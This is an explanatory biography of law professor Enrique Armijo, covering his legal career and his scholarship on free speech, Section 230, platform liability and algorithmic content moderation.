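# Enrique Armijo: His Career and His Work on Free Speech, Algorithms and AI

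## Who is Enrique Armijo, and what did he do before he taught law?

Enrique Armijo is a professor at Elon University School of Law in North Carolina who writes about free speech and new communications technology. His work bears on AI because online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which host and arrange users' posts, rely on AI systems to help decide which posts stay up, and he has written about what the law should require of them when they do. "Technology drives innovation in free speech law," he told Elon University early in his teaching career, adding that the law always lags behind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's short biography, *Enrique Armijo*, lists essays by him on Facebook's power over speech and on "jawboning", in which officials pressure platforms to take posts down.

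### The law behind disputes over online speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government bodies, such as Congress, a city council or a state university, from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. It does not bind private companies. Armijo explained the difference on local television after a North Carolina teacher was fired for comments about the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. According to Elon University's summary of the interview, *Elon law professor interviewed by WFMY on free speech*, he said private employers can set their own guidelines for what staff say. The First Amendment does bind public employers, but he said they still have "the right to manage the workplace".

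The same distinction applies to disputes about platforms. A resident can invoke the First Amendment if a city orders him to delete a post that insults the mayor, but he has no First Amendment claim against Facebook if it deletes the post under its own rules. Facebook may even have a First Amendment claim of its own. Courts have long protected a newspaper's editorial judgment, meaning its choice of what to carry and how to present it, and platforms claim the same protection for their choices.

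Lawyers use the term "content moderation" for those choices to remove, block, label or demote what users post. People make some of them, but there are far too many posts for people to review alone. Software can compare an upload with a store of banned images, or estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, and then act on the result or pass the post to a human reviewer. Such systems make mistakes, taking down lawful speech and leaving up harmful posts.

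Section 230, a statute Congress passed in 1996, largely determines who pays for the second kind of mistake. Suppose a customer falsely writes on Facebook that a named baker puts rat poison in the bread. The baker can sue the customer for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A suit against Facebook would generally fail, even if Facebook had left the post up after the baker complained, because Section 230 forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. A newspaper that printed the same accusation in a reader's letter would not have this protection.

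Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court ruling against the online service Prodigy. The court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for what users wrote on its message boards because it screened the boards. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that penalty for moderating, and it separately protects a platform that takes material down in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or words that the platform writes itself.

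### Education, clerkship and Oxford

Armijo earned a B.A. at the University of Florida, then an M.A. and a J.D., the standard American law degree, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His Elon University faculty profile, *Enrique Armijo*, lists the degrees without years. While at Chapel Hill, he worked at WXYC, the student-run radio station, according to *Armijo, Enrique* (2016), an entry in the archival database SNAC.

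He was also editor-in-chief of the *North Carolina Law Review*. Students run most American law reviews. They choose among articles that professors submit and check every sentence and citation, which gives student editors unusual say over what legal scholars publish. Armijo later talked about the job in Scholastica's *Law review is more than publication deadlines*. He thought its value for a future lawyer was the precision that comes from editing other people's work, which he did not think the rest of law school could teach. He also said that an editor-in-chief has won an election among a small group of students and should not speak of "my staff".

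His first legal jobs were in North Carolina and Washington. *Elon Law welcomes four faculty members*, Elon University's announcement of his appointment, mentions that he was a law clerk at Brooks Pierce and Smith Moore, two firms with offices in Greensboro and Raleigh. After law school he clerked for Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where clerks research cases and help prepare opinions. The court hears a large share of the challenges to federal agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters.

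Before he entered private practice, he was also a visiting scholar in the University of Oxford's Programme for Comparative Media Law and Policy. There he worked on international media law projects and compared US and European rules on how much of a country's press and broadcasting one owner may control. Elon gives no dates for the clerkship or the Oxford post. If he worked on the Guantanamo case that his profile lists, he had joined his law firm by June 2008.

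### Practice at Covington & Burling

At the Washington office of the law firm Covington & Burling, Armijo gave advice on media law to reporters, news outlets and trade groups. He also worked on written arguments for Supreme Court cases, and he briefed or argued cases in lower appeals courts. His biographies at Elon and Wake Forest University School of Law, where he teaches, describe this work in the same terms. Neither mentions an oral argument before the Supreme Court.

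Much of this practice concerned broadcasters and the FCC, which regulates them. *Brief of Petitioners National Association of Broadcasters*, by Mago, Timmerman and colleagues, challenged an FCC order. Armijo and his Covington colleague Robert A. Long Jr. appeared on the brief as counsel for a coalition of television stations in smaller markets. The three Supreme Court matters in his profile cover a wider range of subjects, and the years printed beside them should be read with care.

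#### *Boumediene v. Bush*

The oldest of them is about detention, not speech. The US military was holding foreigners at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, as "enemy combatants", and some of them sought habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner makes the government justify a detention before a judge. In 2006, Congress passed a statute that stripped the courts of power to hear these petitions. The detainees were left with a narrow review, in a single appeals court, of findings by military tribunals. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the Constitution gave them a right to habeas corpus and, if so, whether the narrow review was an adequate substitute.

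On the first point, the government argued that the detainees were outside the Constitution's reach because Cuba kept formal sovereignty over the base under a 1903 lease. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test. The United States had held complete control of Guantanamo for more than a century, and in the majority's view, the political branches could not use a contract to decide whether the Constitution applied there. The majority also found the substitute for habeas inadequate because detainees before the tribunals had no lawyer, might never learn the most critical allegations, and faced unlimited hearsay. The Court therefore struck down the ban on habeas petitions. SCOTUSblog's *Boumediene/Al-Odah v. Bush* records the vote as 5 to 4. The Court ruled on June 12, 2008, so the year in Armijo's profile is correct.

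Covington was on the winning side. The opinion lists David H. Remes of the firm as counsel for a group of detainees whose case the Court heard together with Boumediene's, but it does not list Armijo. Junior lawyers often work on a case without being listed, so this does not contradict his profile, but the size of his contribution is unknown.

#### *Odyssey Marine Exploration v. Spain*

In 2007 Odyssey Marine Exploration, a shipwreck company from Tampa, Florida, found 17 tons of silver and gold coins in international waters off Gibraltar. The coins came from the *Nuestra Señora de las Mercedes*, a Spanish frigate that the British navy had sunk in 1804. Spain had turned down an invitation to join the project and not authorized the salvage, according to Courthouse News' *Avast, Ye Hunters of Spain's Sunken Treasure*. Covington represented Spain.

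The main issue was foreign sovereign immunity, the rule that American courts generally have no jurisdiction over another state or its property. A warship is plainly state property, but whether immunity also covers private commercial cargo aboard one was a harder question. SCOTUSblog's *De Aliaga v. Spain* shows that a linked petition asked the Supreme Court to decide it. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, had sided with Spain in September 2011. Courthouse News reported that the court had found Spain to be the rightful owner, but the question put to the Supreme Court was about immunity, and a court can decline to hear a property claim without deciding who owns the property.

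The Supreme Court never decided the case. The docket of the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) shows that Odyssey filed its petition in February 2012, Spain opposed it in April, and the Court denied it on May 14. A denial leaves the lower court's decision standing without ruling on whether it was correct. The profile's "S. Ct. 2012" has the right year but could lead readers to expect a Supreme Court judgment. The docket lists James A. Goold as Covington's lead lawyer for Spain. It does not list Armijo, but such a docket would not normally name everyone who worked on a brief.

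#### *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*

His name does appear in the documents for the broadcasting case. They also show that the profile's date of 2011 is the year of his firm's brief. The Court heard argument in January 2012 and decided the case that June.

A 1927 federal statute prohibits indecent language on the air. The FCC rarely enforced it until the 1970s, when it acted against a radio station for a midafternoon broadcast of George Carlin's 12-minute monologue "Filthy Words". The Supreme Court narrowly upheld that action in 1978, in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation*, stressing how often Carlin had repeated the words. For decades afterward the FCC took no action over a single, passing expletive. In 2004 it reversed its staff's decision to clear a live awards show on which the singer Bono swore once, and announced that certain words were indecent no matter how briefly a station aired them.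 It then applied the new rule to programs from 2002 and 2003: two live music awards shows on Fox, and an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* with just under seven seconds of nudity.

Covington represented the associations of CBS and NBC affiliates, some 455 local stations, most of which the networks did not own. Long, Blake and colleagues (2011) made two constitutional arguments against the FCC in *Brief for Respondents CBS Television Network Affiliates Association and NBC Television Affiliates*. They first argued that the FCC's policy was too vague to satisfy due process, which requires a rule clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The FCC judged offensiveness by weighing three listed factors and "possibly other" ones that it never identified. They also argued that the policy violated the First Amendment because it went well past what *Pacifica* had allowed, served no substantial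 government interest, and restricted more speech than any such interest could justify.

The brief's most concrete point is about local stations, which generally cannot cut a stray expletive from a live network program but would be liable for airing it. Congress had raised the maximum fine from $32,500 to $325,000, and the FCC had warned that stations could lose their licenses for repeated violations. The lawyers argued that these risks might lead stations to stop covering live local events. First Amendment lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment leads speakers to hold back even what the law permits.

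A platform could say much the same about liability for its users' posts, since it also carries words that it did not write and cannot fully screen in advance. But the resemblance is weak evidence of what Armijo himself believed in 2011, because a brief presents a client's case and this one lists four lawyers: Long, Jonathan D. Blake, Jennifer A. Johnson and Armijo. The counsel list printed with Kennedy's opinion in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012) includes the same four, and neither document shows who drafted which part.

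On June 21, 2012, the Court ruled for the broadcasters on narrow grounds, holding that the FCC had failed to give fair notice, before the broadcasts aired, that fleeting expletives and momentary nudity could count as indecent. The vote was 8 to 0, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*. The justices set aside the appeals court's broader judgment that the whole policy was vague. They did not rule on the First Amendment argument, which left the FCC free to keep or revise its policy, subject to future challenges. Armijo had left practice for teaching before any such challenge came, joining Elon's full-time law faculty for the 2012–13 academic year.

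## What has he taught, led and written at Elon Law?

Armijo started at Elon as an assistant professor and was an associate professor by October 2017. The university's trustees promoted him to full professor on March 11, almost certainly in 2019. Elon University's *Board of Trustees promotes two Elon Law scholars* omits the year, but the university's *Elon Law scholar predicts N.C. justice trends for regional newspapers*, about a January 2019 article, still calls him an associate professor.

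He was also associate dean for academic affairs from 2016 to 2021, according to his Wake Forest biography. Elon University's *New administrators appointed at Elon Law* credits him with guiding the school's move to a two-and-a-half-year law degree (most American schools take three years). He also worked on the school's reaccreditation by the American Bar Association and oversaw efforts to keep students on track to graduate during the COVID-19 pandemic. The dean, Luke Bierman, praised his "deft guidance", but a tribute to a departing colleague is weak evidence of how well the changes worked. Armijo returned to ordinary faculty duties in summer 2021, the year he published his two articles on platforms and algorithms.

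### Teaching

Armijo has taught torts, the law of civil wrongs such as defamation and careless driving, since his first years at Elon. He told Elon University, in *Enrique Armijo advances international freedom of expression*, that he wants first-year students to look for weaknesses in court opinions and in their own arguments, because opposing lawyers will do the same. His other subjects are the First Amendment, constitutional law, media and internet law, and administrative law, which governs agencies such as the FCC. He also teaches Torts and Freedom of Speech at Wake Forest, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Those subjects suit his research, since a proposal to make platforms pay for harm caused by users' posts raises questions about both tort law and free speech.

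The American Law Institute elected Armijo a member in October 2017. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often follow although no legislature has enacted them. Armijo told Elon University that he introduces students to the Restatement of Torts on the first day of class every year.

He has also taught international freedom of expression in The Hague, through Elon's partnership with Stetson University College of Law in Florida. Stetson Law (2022) described four weeklong courses in The Hague that July, including "Freedom of Expression: Modern Challenges and Comparative Perspectives". It did not name that course's teacher, but the subject matches Armijo's.

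### Research affiliations

Three university centers list Armijo as a fellow or affiliate, in addition to his job at Elon. One is Yale Law School's Information Society Project, where scholars study how new information technology affects law and society. He was already an affiliate fellow there in September 2014. Another is the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life at UNC-Chapel Hill, which studies the role of digital media in politics. His biographies mention no particular project at either.

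Armijo took up a research project on disinformation, lies and the First Amendment at George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics. The subject is difficult for American lawyers because a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely by being false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. A law against disinformation therefore usually has to target something more than falsehood, such as fraud or damage to a person's reputation.

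Armijo also has connections outside universities. In September 2014 he joined the academic advisers of the Free State Foundation, a Washington think tank that lobbies Congress and the FCC on communications policy, according to Elon University's *Enrique Armijo named an Advisor at The Free State Foundation*. In 2022 he took part in a panel at the national convention of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. The panel discussed whether informal pressure from the executive branch threatens free speech. The society states that appearing at its events implies no endorsement or other relationship, so his participation shows an interest in the subject but little about his politics.

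### Advice on press law abroad

Armijo has advised governments and private groups on media law in countries including Rwanda, Jordan and Yemen. His best-documented project was in Myanmar, which was emerging from about 50 years of military rule. He worked there for the US State Department, with a center for global communication studies at the University of Pennsylvania.

His tasks included drafting and advising on new press laws. He interviewed officials and people in the media, and met journalists and interest groups. Myanmar had only just legalized private daily newspapers when Elon University described the project in 2013. Armijo said his role was to help "create a climate receptive to free expression", and he measured progress by whether people had more freedom to speak than the day before. Elon did not identify the provisions he drafted or say whether Myanmar adopted them. The army seized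 power again in February 2021 and has since closed independent news outlets and jailed journalists.

His current profile introduces the Myanmar work with the words "most recently". Elon University's *Enrique Armijo posits new approach to application of First Amendment* used the same phrase in 2014, so it does not show that he has worked in Myanmar since that year.

### Early articles on government control of speech

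Much of his early scholarship on American law concerned the government's power over where and how people speak. In 2013 he was preparing an article on a North Carolina statute that made it a crime to call an auction without a license. Such a licensing rule can be a prior restraint, a government order or rule that stops speech before it reaches anyone. The state wanted to prevent fraud at auctions. Armijo argued that it could do so while restricting speech less, and that the industry had long policed itself. A defender of the statute could reply that calling bids is part of a commercial service, and that states also license lawyers, whose work also involves speech.

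#### Speech on government networks

Besides licensing speakers, a city that runs an internet network can block a website, exclude a user or switch the network off. In August 2011, the San Francisco Bay Area's transit agency cut mobile phone service in some of its stations to prevent a protest.

American lawyers would normally approach such a case through the public forum doctrine, which sorts government property by its use for speech. In streets and parks, officials need a very strong reason to exclude speech because of its content. On property the government has not opened to public debate, such as a military base, they may impose reasonable limits that do not favor one viewpoint. In *Kill Switches, Forum Doctrine, and the First Amendment's Digital Future*, Armijo (2014) argued that this doctrine gives too little protection to speech outside shared physical space.

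He proposed that the law treat a government network much like a common carrier, such as a telephone company, which has to connect calls without choosing among customers or conversations. A city would likewise have to carry its users' traffic, and courts would presume that discrimination between users or uses was unconstitutional. Armijo thought existing rules were enough for the remaining disputes. A city could still act against incitement, for instance, which American law defines as speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

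But cities also set terms of use, and some require users to give up any right to sue over disconnection. Armijo responded with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. If the First Amendment requires a city to carry a resident's speech, the city cannot avoid that duty by having the resident agree to its terms.

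He applied this argument to public Wi-Fi in *Government-provided Internet access*, an article in the Fordham Urban Law Journal's 2014 symposium issue, *Smart Law for Smart Cities*. The article begins with a free network that New York City announced for Harlem in December 2013. The network was to cover 95 blocks and reach nearly 80,000 residents. A private company, Sky-Packets, would provide the access and manage the traffic on the city's behalf.

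Although the company was a private firm, Armijo concluded that the First Amendment would bind it as a "state actor" because it provided a public service for the city. He acknowledged that this was the more controversial part of his case. In his view, neither the city nor its contractor could therefore freely block traffic because of its content, even to prevent lawbreaking. The reasoning does not extend to Facebook, which runs its own service for its own purposes.

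In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required public libraries to filter obscene images if they wanted certain federal funds. Four justices said that internet access in a library is not a public forum, which fits Armijo's view that the forum doctrine offers users little help. But a city could cite the ruling to defend some blocking. Armijo's side could answer that libraries have always selected their collections, whereas a citywide network only carries what residents send and receive.

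In July 2014 he took the issue to the FCC, which was considering whether to override state laws that stopped cities from building their own broadband networks. His filing collected examples of terms that public networks imposed. Levine (2014), in *Net Neutrality and the First Amendment Rights of Users of Government-Run Networks*, reported that some barred users from sending "material that is abusive or hateful". Others barred users from posting comments meant to annoy on outside blogs, even where the blog allowed them. Much abusive and hateful speech is lawful, and a government ban on it would ordinarily fail in court.

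Armijo proposed that the FCC override the state laws only for cities that protected their users' speech. The agency overrode laws in Tennessee and North Carolina in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled the next year that it lacked the power to do so.

#### "You can say it somewhere else"

Governments also restrict speech without regard to its message, for example by banning loudspeakers at night or closing a street to marchers. Courts generally uphold such a rule if it serves a significant interest, does not restrict much more speech than necessary, and leaves the speaker "ample alternative channels" of communication. Armijo attacked the last requirement in a 2016 article in the Washington and Lee Law Review (volume 73, issue 4). He argued that judges often use this apparent safeguard for speakers to excuse restrictions, reasoning that the speaker could have made the point elsewhere.

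He traced the idea to *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. He studied the justices' case files and found the origin of the test in a separate opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. He called the test "a misguided afterthought" that had since come to decide cases.

A later example is the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, where the city closed part of downtown to protesters. A federal appeals court accepted the restriction, even though it kept protesters away from the delegates they most wanted to persuade. Armijo wants courts to ask whether the speaker's chosen way of communicating is incompatible with the interest the government is trying to protect. The Supreme Court used similar language in 1972, in a case about a noisy demonstration beside a school.

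His test would make the government explain why a protest within sight of the delegates was incompatible with their safety. The speaker could still lose. In O'Brien's case, the government said it needed registrants to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, and a judge who believed this could still find that burning a card was incompatible with that interest. The outcome would depend largely on how closely courts examined such claims.

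In *Explaining the Persistence of the "Ample Alternative Channels" Test*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry (2017) found Armijo's solution convincing but thought he had not fully explained why the old test survived. Part of Berry's explanation is that judges use "channel" for different things. A letter is the same whether it travels by truck or by plane. A flyer and a blog post may carry the same text to different readers, while burning a real $100 bill conveys something that burning a fake one does not. A court that treats all of these as interchangeable can miss a loss of audience or meaning.

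Berry also warned against basing protection on the speaker's autonomy, one of the two theories of free speech that Armijo had discussed. Berry thought this approach could protect choices that make no difference to any audience. He preferred to ask whether a rule changes what listeners experience and, if it does, to apply a strict test such as Armijo's.

### Recent work and public commentary

In his later work, Armijo turned to private platforms. *The Elgar Companion to Freedom of Speech and Expression* (Bhagwat and Chen, 2026), published in May, includes his chapter "Online Must-Carry in Comparative Perspective". Must-carry laws require companies to distribute speech they would rather leave out. According to Elon University's *Elon Law professor contributes chapter to leading free speech volume*, he compares the Texas and Florida laws that limit platforms' power to remove posts or users with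 international human rights law, which protects a right to receive information. He also examines how other countries weigh platforms' rights against users' rights. The chapter grew out of his course in The Hague.

This subject, like his 2014 proposal, concerns a duty to carry other people's speech. But Facebook, unlike a city, can invoke the First Amendment against such a duty.

In September 2025 he moderated a panel on First Amendment litigation at the *Elon Law Review*'s symposium. One of its main subjects was "actual malice", the rule that public officials and public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Elon University's *Elon Law speaker* reports that Lauren Gailey of Duquesne University wanted a more practical standard based on professional responsibility. Amanda Martin of Duke University said that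 jurors often find the rule confusing and may already be moving toward one based on gross negligence. Speakers on the other two panels discussed AI, including chatbots that falsely accuse people of wrongdoing, but the report mentions no comment by Armijo on AI.

Journalists often ask him what the First Amendment covers. During protests over police conduct, he told a local television station that nobody has a First Amendment right to block a highway, according to Elon University's *Elon Law scholar discusses First Amendment and protests*. He added that the authorities often go too far in preventing such conduct. In 2021 several states increased penalties for offenses at demonstrations, and he thought people challenging these laws should stress the effect on peaceful protesters. Someone who cannot tell whether a protest will lead to arrest is "just going to sit at home", he said in an interview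 quoted in Elon University's *Elon Law professor discusses legal challenges to ‘anti-riot’ laws*.

In April 2024 he spoke to NPR about a Brooklyn woman who had lost her job after a video showed her tearing down a poster in support of Israeli hostages. People identified her online, and her employer received thousands of emails demanding her dismissal. According to Elon University's *Elon Law scholar featured in NPR report on doxxing*, he thought the First Amendment was not really at issue when private people put up flyers, tore them down or criticized one another online.

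A public employer is harder to classify because it is both a government body and a boss. In his interview about the teacher fired over comments on Charlie Kirk, Armijo said that courts balance the employee's interest against the employer's, according to Elon University. The Supreme Court set out that approach in 1968, when it ruled for a teacher whose school board had fired him for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper.

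## How did his research reach algorithms, and why does he oppose a duty of reasonable moderation?

By 2018 Armijo had turned from government control of speech to control by companies. That October, he published *Meet the New Governors, Same as the Old Governors*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responding to Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studies how platforms write and apply their rules. He split content moderation into two problems. One was what people may say about others. He thought defamation law still handled this well and that moderators could borrow from it. Facebook, for example, searched Google News to decide whether the target of bullying was a public figure. Armijo pointed out that if every result concerns the bullying, the target is a private person, because under defamation law an attacker cannot make someone a public figure by attacking her.

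The other problem was who may speak. The First Amendment protects anonymous speakers, and Armijo thought platforms had extended that protection too far, helping harassers at "a frightening cost". The essay did not discuss AI, and Armijo did not side with the platforms in it. He closed by suggesting that if the companies did not act, users might stop consenting to their rule.

Armijo was equally critical of politicians who wanted to regulate moderation by law. In June 2019 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that would have required the largest platforms to show the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they moderated without political bias. That summer Armijo defended Section 230 in a column for the St. Louis Post-Dispatch. According to Elon University's *The wrong way to fix social media* (2019), he wrote that conservatives "should be embarrassed" to support such an idea, because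 a publisher's choice of what to publish is protected speech. He added that "the government cannot command neutrality from the powerful".

Armijo turned to algorithms the following year. *Reasonableness as Censorship* (Armijo, 2020), a working paper for a conference at George Mason University, has "Algorithmic Content Moderation" in its subtitle. By then the largest platforms planned to use software for much of their moderation. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2018 that AI would eventually find most harmful posts, and YouTube's users were uploading 500 hours of video a minute. A law requiring careful moderation would therefore raise the question of how much software a careful platform uses.

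The finished article, *Reasonableness as Censorship*, came out in the Florida Law Review in 2021. Armijo dropped "algorithmic" from the subtitle but kept a section called "The Algorithm Problem". In the first footnote, he names two funders, the Gray Center for the Study of the Administrative State, which had held the conference, and the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian nonprofit whose support fits the article's conclusion. He also thanks Olivier Sylvain, a law professor who wants Section 230 changed.

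### The proposal he answers

Armijo discusses many reform plans, but he mainly criticizes one by Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor, and Benjamin Wittes, editor of the legal site Lawfare. In *The Internet Will Not Break*, Citron and Wittes (2017) would have preferred courts to read Section 230 more narrowly. Failing that, they wanted Congress to reserve the immunity for a platform "that takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". A platform that failed this test would lose its immunity, but the plaintiff would still have to prove her case.

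Citron and Wittes began with Omegle, a site that paired strangers for private chats and warned visitors that sexual predators used it. A business that rented out private rooms on those terms would have to do much more than post a warning, but under the usual reading of Section 230 Omegle did not. Citron and Wittes argued that this leaves the companies best placed to prevent harm with no incentive to do so. They added that it also harms speech, since people who face online abuse often shut down their blogs and accounts. They replied to the fear that liability would wreck the industry by saying that carmakers had nearly total protection from suits over crash injuries through the 1960s, and that cars became far safer once that protection weakened.

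Their test was meant to account for a platform's size. They expected Twitter to keep its immunity even though it had missed some pro-terrorism accounts, because it had removed nearly 377,000 of them in six months. They expected Omegle to lose its immunity.

### Why he thinks "reasonable" would become "whatever Facebook does"

Negligence law ordinarily holds a person or firm liable for harm if it took less care than a reasonable one would have taken. Armijo accepts that this test works for cars and medicines, because companies in each industry make similar products and need money and expertise to enter it. Companies that host speech have much less in common. Section 230 covers Facebook and YouTube, but also Wikipedia, Dropbox, dating apps and newspaper comment pages. These services carry different material and differ enormously in what they can spend on checking it.

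Courts and juries would still need a standard to measure a defendant against, and Armijo expects them to use the published procedures of the biggest companies. He draws a comparison with ride services. Uber tracks its drivers by satellite, so if a passenger were hurt in a smaller firm's car, a jury could easily decide that any careful service would have used the same technology. Jurors also tend to see an accident as more foreseeable once they know it happened. Armijo concludes that platforms would in effect face strict liability.

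AI widens the gap. Armijo doubts that software can judge speech that depends on context, such as defamation, but he thinks courts might expect platforms to use it anyway if the leading firms do. He thinks probably only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter could meet a standard built on AI, so the reform would strengthen the companies that many reformers want to weaken. Zuckerberg gave this argument some support in March 2021, when he proposed to Congress that platforms should earn immunity by showing that they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content. He said the systems should be proportionate to a platform's size, but Armijo thought "proportionate" was as vague as "reasonable".

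He also expects platforms to delete too much. A single post earns a platform almost nothing, but a lawsuit over it could be expensive, so a cautious company will remove any post that might get it sued.

His remaining objection comes from tort law, which generally treats causing harm as worse than failing to stop someone else from causing it. An Ohio court held in 1970 that a building's owner was not liable for defamatory graffiti on its wall, even though the victim had told the owner about it. Armijo argues that a platform that leaves a post up is in the same position. But he also cites a 1952 California case that was decided against tavern owners who left a defamatory message on their bathroom wall. He says that case is different because the owners kept inviting customers in. Platforms also keep inviting users in, so the older cases support his argument less than he suggests.

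### The same post on two sites

Suppose a man posts a nude photograph of his former girlfriend on Facebook and on a model-railway forum that two volunteers run for 3,000 members. She complains to both sites on a Friday night. Facebook removes the photograph within an hour. One of the volunteers finds her email on Monday morning and deletes the photograph from the forum. She sues both sites.

Today Section 230 would probably end both cases at the start. Under the 2017 proposal, each site would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Facebook would describe its image-matching software and round-the-clock reviewers. The woman's lawyer could then use that evidence against the forum, because the tools existed and the volunteers had not used them. If the jury agreed, the forum would lose its immunity while Facebook kept its own. The volunteers would have legal bills even if they won, and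 next time they might delete whatever anyone complained about, including a member's truthful warning about a dishonest dealer.

Citron and Wittes would answer that their test takes differences between sites into account. Two volunteers can read every post on a quiet forum, and a jury could find a weekend's delay reasonable for them but not for Facebook. Armijo argues that juries would ignore such differences, but he relies on an analogy with Uber and research on hindsight rather than verdicts against small sites. Small sites may also be able to share tools instead of building their own. Citron (2023), in *How to Fix Section 230*, describes a database of digital fingerprints of intimate images, created for Facebook and Instagram, that TikTok and the dating app Bumble had joined.

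The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer, and Citron conceded much of it. She wrote that she and Wittes "did not grapple with" the problem that firms could not know in advance which precautions would be enough. Her new version covers only intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyberharassment. It also specifies the steps platforms should take: let people report abuse, have a process for handling reports, try to stop abuse from recurring, keep records that help identify abusers, and remove both intimate images posted without consent and material a court has found unlawful. The FTC or another expert agency could update the list.

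The railway forum could manage most of this with a working email address and some attention. But Citron accepted that platforms could no longer get such cases dismissed at the outset, and that some would settle weak claims to avoid the expense. She also accepted that platforms would delete some lawful posts because someone disliked them, but thought the risk worth taking to protect people whom abuse drives offline. As for small firms, she noted that a site with few employees can torment thousands of women. Her revision therefore answers Armijo's complaint about vagueness better than his complaints about cost and deletion, where they mainly disagree about whose lost speech matters more.

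### Can a platform be a defective product?

Some plaintiffs avoid the question of whether a platform took reasonable care by suing under strict products liability, which makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was not careless. They argue that the platform's design caused the harm, not what a user wrote. Armijo replies that most courts had recognized this argument as a pretext, and he relies on two cases in particular.

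In *Herrick v. Grindr*, a man's former partner made fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr. The profiles suggested he wanted strangers to act out rape fantasies, and men came looking for him at home and at work. Citron and Wittes say the company ignored more than 50 reports. Herrick sued over the app's design, including its location feature and its inability to detect abusive accounts. In 2018, a federal court in New York held that Section 230 barred these claims because they were really about Grindr's failure to remove what a user had posted. An appeals court agreed.

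*Daniel v. Armslist* concerned a website for buying and selling guns. A man legally barred from having a gun bought one through the site and committed a mass shooting. The plaintiff argued that the site's design had made the sale possible. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled for Armslist in 2019, reasoning that people could use the same features for lawful sales.

These rulings interpret a statute, which Congress could change. Armijo therefore adds a constitutional argument from *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Under such a rule, a bookseller would sell only the books he had time to inspect, so lawful books would disappear along with obscene ones. Armijo thinks strict liability would have the same effect on platforms. The argument is strong against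 liability without fault, but it offers little help to a defendant like Grindr, which had received repeated complaints. It also doesn't rule out a negligence standard that applies only after a platform has notice.

He also cites the American Law Institute's Restatement on products liability, which treats a product as a physical thing, separate from any information it carries. In the leading case, two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and the court refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. The distinction suits a complaint about what a user posted better than one about an app's location feature, which does more than convey information.

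### The remedies he accepts

Armijo accepts a role for government if it gives people more information and does not suppress speech. He favors disclosing who pays for online political ads, as the Honest Ads Act would require. That bill would extend broadcasting's record-keeping rules to platforms. It would also require them to make "reasonable efforts" to keep foreigners from buying election ads, so he evidently accepts a reasonableness test when the duty is narrow. He acknowledges that such disclosure would not cover false stories that users spread for free.

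He also thinks government may be able to require platforms to label deepfakes, meaning manipulated video or audio, when the platforms have the technical means. One of his examples is a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. In August 2025, however, a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election material, holding that it was barred by Section 230, the statute Armijo defends.

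### *Anderson v. TikTok* and after

The most direct challenge to Armijo's account of the law came from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, on August 27, 2024. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, after TikTok recommended a video of it to her. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok knew about the challenge and had defectively designed its recommendation algorithm.

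The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said a month earlier that platforms engage in protected speech when they curate other people's posts. Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable* quotes the central step in the court's reasoning, that Section 230 covers only information "provided by another" and TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. The court sent the case back without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

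Armijo had treated Section 230 and the First Amendment as two layers of protection, so a platform that lost one would still have the other. In *Anderson*, the court used the First Amendment argument as a reason to deny protection under Section 230. His point about failing to act also doesn't resolve the case, because a platform that recommends a video does more than leave it up. And a company that knew of the danger is unlike the bookseller in *Smith*. His constitutional argument is still available, since TikTok could raise the First Amendment in the lower court, but a defendant may have to go through far more litigation before winning on that ground.

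The decision drew criticism from people who disagree about platform liability. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose warning about start-ups Armijo had cited, thought the court had in effect abolished Section 230 immunity within its territory (*Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, 2024). McBrien, writing for the privacy group EPIC, agreed that Section 230 should not block claims about TikTok's own design but doubted the court's reasoning (*In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, 2024).

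Other courts have stayed closer to Armijo's view. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a suit claiming that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. That July, a divided New York appeals court dismissed claims against several platforms over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The court reasoned that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead of Section 230.

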